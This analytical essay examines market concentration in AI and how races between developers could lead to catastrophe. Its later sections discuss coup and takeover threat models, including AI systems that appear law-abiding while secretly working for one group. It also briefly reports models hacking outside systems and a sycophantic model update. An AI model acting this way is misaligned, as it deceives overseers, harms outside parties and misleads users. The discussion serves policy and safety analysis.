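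### The case for natural monopoly

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market at lower cost than several could. Training a model costs a great deal and answering one more request costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as sales grow. It also costs less for one company to adapt its models to many uses than for separate companies to cover one use each. Being first brings further advantages, and skilled staff, data and computing power are scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

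The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that training costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. They assume that training a frontier model costs roughly $1 billion and that answering users' requests costs $5 billion a year, and they put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion.

With those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve the whole market. Two companies that split the same customers would spend $7 billion in total, because each has to train a model. The market therefore fits the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, unless a single company runs out of capacity. But the second company adds only a sixth to the total cost, and $13 billion of revenue would cover both. So Goldstein and Salib are right that a competitor could survive, provided that competition doesn't push prices down to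 the cost of answering requests.

However, their $1 billion covers only one training run. A developer also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and, soon, the next model. OpenAI's operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026 suggests that staying at the frontier now costs far more. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to investment in research and growth, which is probably correct, but an investment that a company has to repeat every year is a recurring cost.

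### What it costs to follow

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that followers can match an old frontier cheaply. They give two reasons. Better techniques halve the cost of training a model to a given standard about every eight months, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. And extra computing power brings diminishing returns, in a pattern called a power law:

error ∝ C^(−α)

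A 2020 study by OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error, which measures how badly it predicts text, is proportional to about C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then have an error only about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). To halve the error, a developer would need about a million times as much computing power.

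Goldstein and Salib give the example of V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It outperformed GPT-4, which was 21 months old and had cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek's training run cost just over $5 million. Critics have pointed out that this figure leaves out the research behind the run, but Goldstein and Salib reply that other companies can now repeat the result without paying for that research again.

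Catching up with a model that is nearly two years old is much cheaper than staying close behind the leader. Goldstein and Salib also cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. If both trends continue, a follower saves money twice, because the leader spent less on its older model and because techniques have improved since. A follower that stays L months behind then pays this fraction of what the leader is spending now:

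2^(−L/8) × 2^(−L/8) = 2^(−L/4)

| Months behind | Cost as a share of the leader's current training cost |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 35% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 24 | 2% |

If a frontier run costs $1 billion, staying six months behind costs about $350 million per run. Amazon and Alibaba can afford that, but most startups cannot. Goldstein and Salib call a model that arrives six months late cheap, but their own sources suggest that it is still expensive, though less so than a frontier model.

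Followers can beat these figures by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's o1. Distillation makes following cheaper, but it only works if followers can use the stronger model. A leader could prevent it by keeping its best model for its own staff. Goldstein and Salib's prediction that fast following will probably continue indefinitely therefore depends partly on which models leaders choose to sell access to.

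### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this for general benchmarks on 3 December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

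Other tests show longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) averages 18 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
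|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Dborin found that on one popular index it had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. He did not trust this projection, because the average across all 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. He was right to be careful, since Raschka measured a three-month lag on that day.

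These comparisons can also understate the leaders' advantage, because they measure the lag from the date a closed model's score becomes public. During the two months when only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the lag behind the best model in use was longer than the lag behind the best model on sale.

An AI developer's income depends more on whether customers switch than on benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's early models for valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. It also reports that Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. OpenAI's service for developers had handled about half as many a day in late March. The dates are months apart and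 tokens on open models usually cost less, so the comparison shows that people use open models heavily, but not that open models have taken an equal share of revenue.

### Why three months may be enough

A company can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. If developers can use AI to build better AI, each generation of models will speed up work on the next. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months of research at today's pace, and each generation doubles the pace for the company that owns it. A follower that starts three months behind and speeds up in the same way will reach each generation three months after the leader, but the leader will make more progress in those three months as the pace increases.

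| Generation | Leader finishes (month) | Follower finishes (month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 |
| 4 | 21 | 24 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 25.5 |

The follower is always three months behind. The two companies have equally good models for nine months of the first year. By the middle of month 22, the leader has the fifth generation while the follower still has the third. If the leader's models let it take customers, win contracts or find flaws in other people's software, a short lead at that point could be worth more than a year's lead today.

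This result depends on each generation of AI doubling the pace of research. Experiments need computing power, so AI can't speed them up as easily as it speeds up writing code. Later generations may also be harder to invent. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the faster pace only offsets the extra work, every generation takes 12 months, and a three-month lead stays at three months.

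A stable lag therefore doesn't rule out compounding. A better test is whether the leaders' capabilities are doubling faster than before. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.6. So far, Mozilla finds that open models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, whereas one would expect the opposite if the leaders were already pulling away. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its estimates use METR's measurements, which others can check.

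### What users' data are worth

Some legal scholars, notably Tejas Narechania, have argued that AI has a feedback loop like that of social media. The developer of a popular model collects more data from its users and uses it to improve the model, which attracts more users.

Goldstein and Salib answer that data from users no longer drives progress. Until late 2024, developers improved models mostly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. Reinforcement learning requires hard problems, a way to check the answers, and virtual environments for training the model, all of which engineers can build without customers. Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic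 update to GPT-4o.

This is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many services have no such test. A program can't easily tell whether a model planned a good holiday or gave useful advice on a quarrel, so users' reactions are one of the few signals available. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from people might matter again for some work, such as an electrician's, though they doubt that the amount of data would be the main constraint. Developers can also use records of users' requests to see where their models fail and decide which environments to build next.

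Market results have mostly supported the view that the feedback loop, in which users supply data that improves the model and attracts more users, is weak. ChatGPT had far more users than Anthropic's Claude for years. If the loop were strong, that should have given OpenAI an unbeatable supply of data, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue.

Data can also protect a developer by giving existing users a reason to stay. An assistant that has stored two years of a person's messages, preferences and projects is more useful to that person than a new one, even if the developer never trains on any of it. This switching cost does not make the product better for anyone else.

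### Falling prices and a little market power

Prices for AI models have fallen quickly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens and cut the price to $2 in June. Its stronger successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 in August. Most of the fall therefore happened within two months and without a new model. Goldstein and Salib also compare these two models, but they date the $10 price to January, before o3 was released. More recently, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60% as much.

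Falling prices do not by themselves prove that companies are competing. Under the pricing rule given earlier, a company with considerable market power also cuts its price by seven-eighths if its marginal cost falls by seven-eighths. Profit margins are more informative, and Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% suggests that rivals are holding its prices down.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power is useful. Drawing on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, they describe a middle level of competition that pushes companies to keep improving but still lets them profit from their improvements. A developer at the frontier earns extra profit for some months until followers take it away, and then has to innovate again. They suggest that today's concentration may be close to ideal, and that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly,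 the best policy might be to do nothing for now.

The evidence that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition is weaker than they imply. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in British industry, but it did not appear in studies of US manufacturing, and nobody has measured where AI falls on such a curve. Their two arguments are also in tension. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to train and earns an extra $200 million a month until a follower matches it. The developer needs five months to recover its money. If followers take six months, it makes a profit, but if they take three, it loses $400 million unless some customers stay. Faster followers give customers better prices today but may give developers less reason to fund the next model.

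Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about prices, they have not shown that power will be dispersed. They describe a possible 2045 in which annual world output has grown from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition is so fierce that they keep only 1% of it as profit. Although the public does well and shareholders do badly, Goldstein and Salib call these companies "immensely powerful". The four would be doing about 6% of the world's economic work, and their chief executives would have great influence over how it was done, despite having little control over prices.

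### Chips and cloud services

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis because, they say, these markets are older and others have studied them at length. They accept that both look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and that a company with market power in either could capture the gains that competition between models would otherwise pass to the public. Their optimistic picture of 2045 therefore depends on what happens in these two markets.

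AI Now argues that companies with large cloud businesses, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, profit no matter who builds the best model. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, each answer costs them less to provide and people ask for more answers. When DeepSeek's success became widely known in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Microsoft had a further hedge, because it was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

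The second half of the argument holds only if demand grows faster than efficiency. Suppose a new technique halves the computing power needed for each answer. If people then ask for three times as many answers, data centres have 50% more work. If they ask for only 50% more answers, data centres have 25% less work and some machines sit idle. Demand has grown fast enough so far. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, long after DeepSeek's release. But this growth depends on customers, and AI Now treats it as guaranteed.

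Concentration also differs greatly between layers of the industry. The chip-making and cloud figures below are estimates from the research firms TrendForce and Synergy Research Group, and are about a year old.

| Layer | Position of the largest companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML is the only maker |
| Contract chip-making | TSMC has about 70% of revenue (2025) |
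| AI chips | Nvidia leads by a wide margin; Google, Amazon and AMD also make them |
| Cloud services | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% (third quarter of 2025) |
| AI models | Anthropic $17bn of revenue, OpenAI about $10bn (third quarter of 2026) |

TSMC's share alone contributes 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip-making. The index for cloud services is about 1,500, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. But that figure covers every kind of cloud service, and far fewer companies can supply a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Market shares for models can't be reliably calculated, because Google does not report what it earns from Gemini separately.

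Goldstein and Salib point out that ties between layers can also increase competition. Google became a rival to Nvidia by designing its own AI chips, and this benefits anyone who buys computing power. It also illustrates AI Now's point, since Google was already one of the richest companies in the world and owned a cloud business that could use the chips. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that US and European regulators are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of this chain.

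### Agents as gatekeepers

A company that owns a popular product can add its AI to that product and reach users who never asked for it. Google added Gemini to its search engine, and Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to Office. This placement becomes more valuable when an assistant can act for people as well as answer them. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents that can shop, make bookings and send messages for users.

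*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The institute thinks one or a few personal AI agents could become the main route between people and everyone who wants to reach them. A company that owned such an agent could charge shops high commissions, favour businesses that pay, and use what it knows about a person to work out the highest price that person would accept. It could also shape the news people see. Colville counts 29 Google products that are connected to Google's assistant or steer users toward the company's own services, and 18 equivalent products at Microsoft.

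An agent could gain this sort of power without a large market share. Suppose a hotel room costs $80 to provide and sells for $100. If guests compare several agents, the hotel can refuse one that demands a $15 commission and still reach the same guests through the others. If each guest relies on a single agent, refusing means losing that agent's guests, so the hotel will pay anything up to $20. This is true even if five agents each have a fifth of the market. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The agents may compete so hard for users that they spend the commissions on free services, which would benefit travellers at the hotels' expense.

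Colville accepts that the danger is smaller where people can change agents easily. The history of chatbots is mildly reassuring. Apple controls the iPhone but has struggled for years to make its assistant, Siri, work well, while OpenAI and Anthropic gained hundreds of millions of users between them without owning a phone or an operating system. But an agent, unlike a chatbot, needs access to its user's email, calendar and payments, and Google and Microsoft can decide how much access a competitor's agent gets.

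*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) gives two further reasons to expect existing platforms to control the first successful agents: people like the convenience of a company they already use, and platforms can buy or obstruct newcomers. It also considers that a new agent company might displace an old platform and then behave the same way. Defenders of the industry cite changes of leader as evidence of healthy competition, but a change like this would not help a hotel that relies on the platform.

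Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a similar problem. According to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, model suppliers also sell competing applications, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and can cut a customer off. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that developers might extend their market power in this way. Open-weight models are the best protection, because a business that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer decides.

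### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Maximilian Gahntz (2026), a policy researcher and senior fellow at Mozilla, sorts these possibilities into four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most besides suppliers of chips and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
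| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large producers, some makers of applications |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Companies with valuable data in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers |

According to Gahntz, frontier developers earn the profits that their valuations assume in only one of four scenarios, Big AI. The owners of chips and computing power do well in all four.

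Current evidence suggests that competing in AI takes a lot of capital, since even a developer six months behind the leader has to spend about a third as much on training. It is less clear whether models are interchangeable. The best open-weight models score almost as well as closed ones and cost less, which suggests that they are. But customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in three months when those cheaper models were available, so many evidently think the remaining difference is worth paying for. The market is somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI.

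Customers' behavior would help distinguish the two. If Anthropic and OpenAI have to cut their prices each time an open-weight model comes close to matching theirs, models are becoming a commodity like oil. If customers keep paying more for the newest model, even when older ones can do their current work, Big AI is closer to the truth. The market would move toward Generic AI if the cost of following the leaders fell relative to what the leaders spend. Specialized Frontiers would become more likely if hospitals or manufacturers found that smaller models trained on their own records kept outperforming general ones.

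### What a bust would change

All four scenarios assume that enough customers eventually pay for the data centres. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if they do not, a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their weaker rivals. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* how the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 set off a five-year depression and bankrupted more than a hundred US railways.

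Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and owes its lenders $1 billion a year. If demand falls and the centre earns only $600 million a year, the company goes bankrupt, even though the machines still work. Another company can then buy the centre for $4 billion in cash and earn 15% a year on it, while charging less than any competitor that is still paying off a loan. Companies that have cash in a crash therefore come out of it with a larger share of the market and lower costs.

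Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta have large profits from other businesses, which smaller cloud companies lack. AI Now describes one of these smaller companies, CoreWeave, as heavily indebted and almost entirely dependent on large customers such as Microsoft, with which it also competes. OpenAI would also be in trouble if investors stopped funding it. But the largest companies have committed to years of spending, so a deep enough crash might leave even them with too many data centres and no wish to buy more.

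A bust can also spread benefits. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, cheap surplus fibre-optic cable helped a new generation of internet companies grow. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this may not happen again, because the companies that own the data centres are better placed to collect the gains than earlier infrastructure owners were. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception. Anyone who had downloaded one could keep using it after its developer closed, though running a large model would still mean renting machines from whoever had bought the data centres.

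## How rivalry for dominance could lead to catastrophe

The competition that lowers AI prices and narrows developers' leads over one another may also make them less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach about 10% of the world's population. Rivalry between developers could contribute to such a catastrophe in two ways. Developers might neglect safety to win, then lose control of what they have built. Or one developer might win, keep control of its AI, and become too powerful for courts, voters or competitors to restrain. Having fewer developers could reduce the danger of a reckless race but make it more likely that one of them gains unchecked power.

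### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can cut safety to win. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the pricing experiments.) Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

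A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both start at complete safety, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only in the half of cases where that team wins, so it costs 0.005. Both teams therefore cut. Once both reach 0.5, a win is only half as likely to end well, so a further cut gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, and they stop. In general, the teams settle at

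s = µ / (e × n)

where s is the safety level and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
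| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both raise the risk of catastrophe. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead.

The risk falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, which in the model means a higher µ. Adding teams can then lower the risk slightly. If µ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

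The model fixes the value of winning at 1, so a larger prize has the same effect as more enmity (e). Suppose a company values its own safe AI at $100 billion and a rival's at $60 billion, so that e is 0.4. If investors would pay a further $50 billion for dominance, winning is worth $150 billion and e rises to 0.6. If none of five teams knows any team's capability, including its own, this raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%.

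These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do, and no regulator or customer punishes carelessness. The model also treats every safe success as a good outcome, no matter what the winner then does with its AI.

### Why a company might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

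For example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and a 40% chance of earning its builder 100. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI expects to lose 60. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it still expects to lose 60 from the catastrophe but also expects to gain 20 from the prize, a net loss of 40. Joining is better, as long as it doesn't make a catastrophe much more likely. If both firms stayed out, neither would lose anything. This could explain why executives both warn about AI and invest billions in it, though they might also invest because they expect it to turn out well.

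### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate the prize from other reasons to hurry. The paper models a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower usually leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

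A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers money sooner. κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because the delay would not change who won and they would all share the added safety.

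| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) that separate the race from the common rule. But if Gan first changes the model so that each lab counts all the danger its own research creates, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

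Even the lower figures are weak evidence that the prize is a major cause of haste. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then chose the value of κ that produced a race of that speed, so the prize accounts for whatever haste the other causes leave unexplained. His model also omits the income that real developers would lose by taking computing power away from customers.

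The model is more useful for showing why extra safety work may achieve less than expected. If every lab has to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by spending more on capabilities too, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

### When rivals hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop AI development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they develop AI only as fast as safety research advances. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

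AI executives describe something like the intermediate case. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers commit neither man to anything, but they suggest that each would want to know what his competitors were doing before he stopped.

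The earlier paper shows why monitoring matters. If a firm's decision to stop takes a long time to become known, its rival keeps going and the firm gains little by stopping, so both may race until disaster strikes. In the later paper, firms can also keep new capabilities secret for a while, which makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information about rivals' strength increased the risk, but the teams in their model could not respond to each other's choices. When firms can respond, information about a rival's conduct can help to end a race, although a firm that can see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

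In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly and wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". Gan points out that the pact sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much by going faster.

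### What people do in race games

In the models, people calculate their interests correctly, so researchers have also tested how real people play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

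The researchers had predicted that higher risks would make people more careful, but players in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. After an opponent chose unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same in the next round were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

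The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show that people would have been more careful without a rival. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The finding that players responded to an opponent's unsafe choices is more convincing, and it fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that advanced language models follow more extreme strategies than people in such races, which could matter if executives ask the models for advice.

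Role-playing games are less controlled but have players represent governments as well as companies. In Intelligence Rising, small teams play the United States, China and large technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from 2020 to 2024. At least 39 of these included people who worked in AI development or policy or were training to do so.

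Companies in the game usually raced each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Several teams frequently reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, and each then had to roll dice to find out whether its system was safe. If each had a 20% chance of failure, for example, three teams would have a 49% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.8³). In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. Good outcomes almost always needed cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

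The three facilitators who reported these patterns had also designed the game and decided what happened when players tried something new. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules encouraged a race, since companies would pull ahead unless governments acted. The games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, such as a desperate attack by the runner-up, but they can't show how likely each one is.

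There is less evidence about real decisions. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Race models predict this sort of decision, but executives can also ignore warnings because they disagree with them or want to save money.

### How a winner could escape control

If the winner builds an AI that does exactly what its owners want, the danger comes from the owners, or from a government that takes over the company. A company would probably need to hold its lead for longer than developers do today to gain lasting power. The OECD found that developers stay among the best for quality and price for only a few months.

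A dominant company could begin by lobbying against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the claim that slowing down for safety would make a country less secure. Google, for example, argued in a submission to the US government that national security required a "pro-innovation approach", which the paper interprets as minimal regulation. Such lobbying is common and often fails, but it would be more dangerous if officials also relied on the company for advice about what its AI could do.

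A company might also gain power without intending to if a government came to rely on its AI for critical operations, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. Suppose a ministry replaces its intelligence analysts with one company's system and would need two years to switch to another. The company could then demand better terms or refuse to cooperate with an investigation, and the ministry would have no quick way to respond. But governments still have power of their own, as the Pentagon showed when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

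The most serious change would be replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of soldiers and police. A government can't treat them too badly, or harm too many people in the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse orders, as members of an elite Soviet unit did in August 1991 when told to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, which collapsed within days. Automated forces might obey such an order, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. This could happen without anyone planning it, if a government automated one department at a time to save money and eventually no longer needed its citizens' consent.

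A small group could also seize power on purpose. In a report on AI-enabled coups, summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of AI systems that would appear to follow the law while secretly working for one person or group. Many systems could derive from a few compromised ones, so whoever tampered with those few might control a whole workforce. The report describes leaders of AI projects as the greatest threat, especially if they have already replaced their employees with loyal AI.

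Fewer conspirators would make a coup easier to hide. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that no AI system refuses to help or reports the plot.

History supports some parts of this account better than others. A commercial company has held political and military power before. The English East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal monopoly, later had more than 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. But it needed the British government's permission to trade and many thousands of people to fight for it, and the government took over its territory in 1858. In Chile, the army overthrew an elected president in 1973 and ended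 46 years of democratic rule, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the coup was entirely the work of humans.

| Step | Precedent | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A company influences the rules it works under | Common in many industries | One AI developer blocks every rule that would restrain it |
| A government depends on one supplier | Common in defence | The government can neither replace the supplier nor take it over |
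| A company rules territory and has an army | The East India Company | A modern company does so against the will of powerful states |
| A small group overthrows a government | Chile in 1973, with the army's help | AI systems do the work of the soldiers and officials |
| Rulers no longer need people's cooperation | None | The whole step |

The conjectural steps depend on AI that can reliably replace people in government and war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such systems might concentrate power in a single country, company or person. If growth kept speeding up, the leader might turn a small, temporary lead into permanent dominance. But other countries would have reasons to resist and weapons to do it with, as the losing teams did in Intelligence Rising.

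### Fewer racers, fewer checks

Armstrong and his colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually meant less risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help. A sole developer with a secure lead could delay a release for a year without fearing that a rival would overtake it. It could also share its safety methods throughout the project, and outsiders would have only one organisation to inspect.

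*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of this kind between companies and a US-led group of allied governments. The partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Its clear lead would weaken the incentive to cut corners. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. The partnership might also fail to end the race, because a rival country that saw it as a military threat could speed up its own work.

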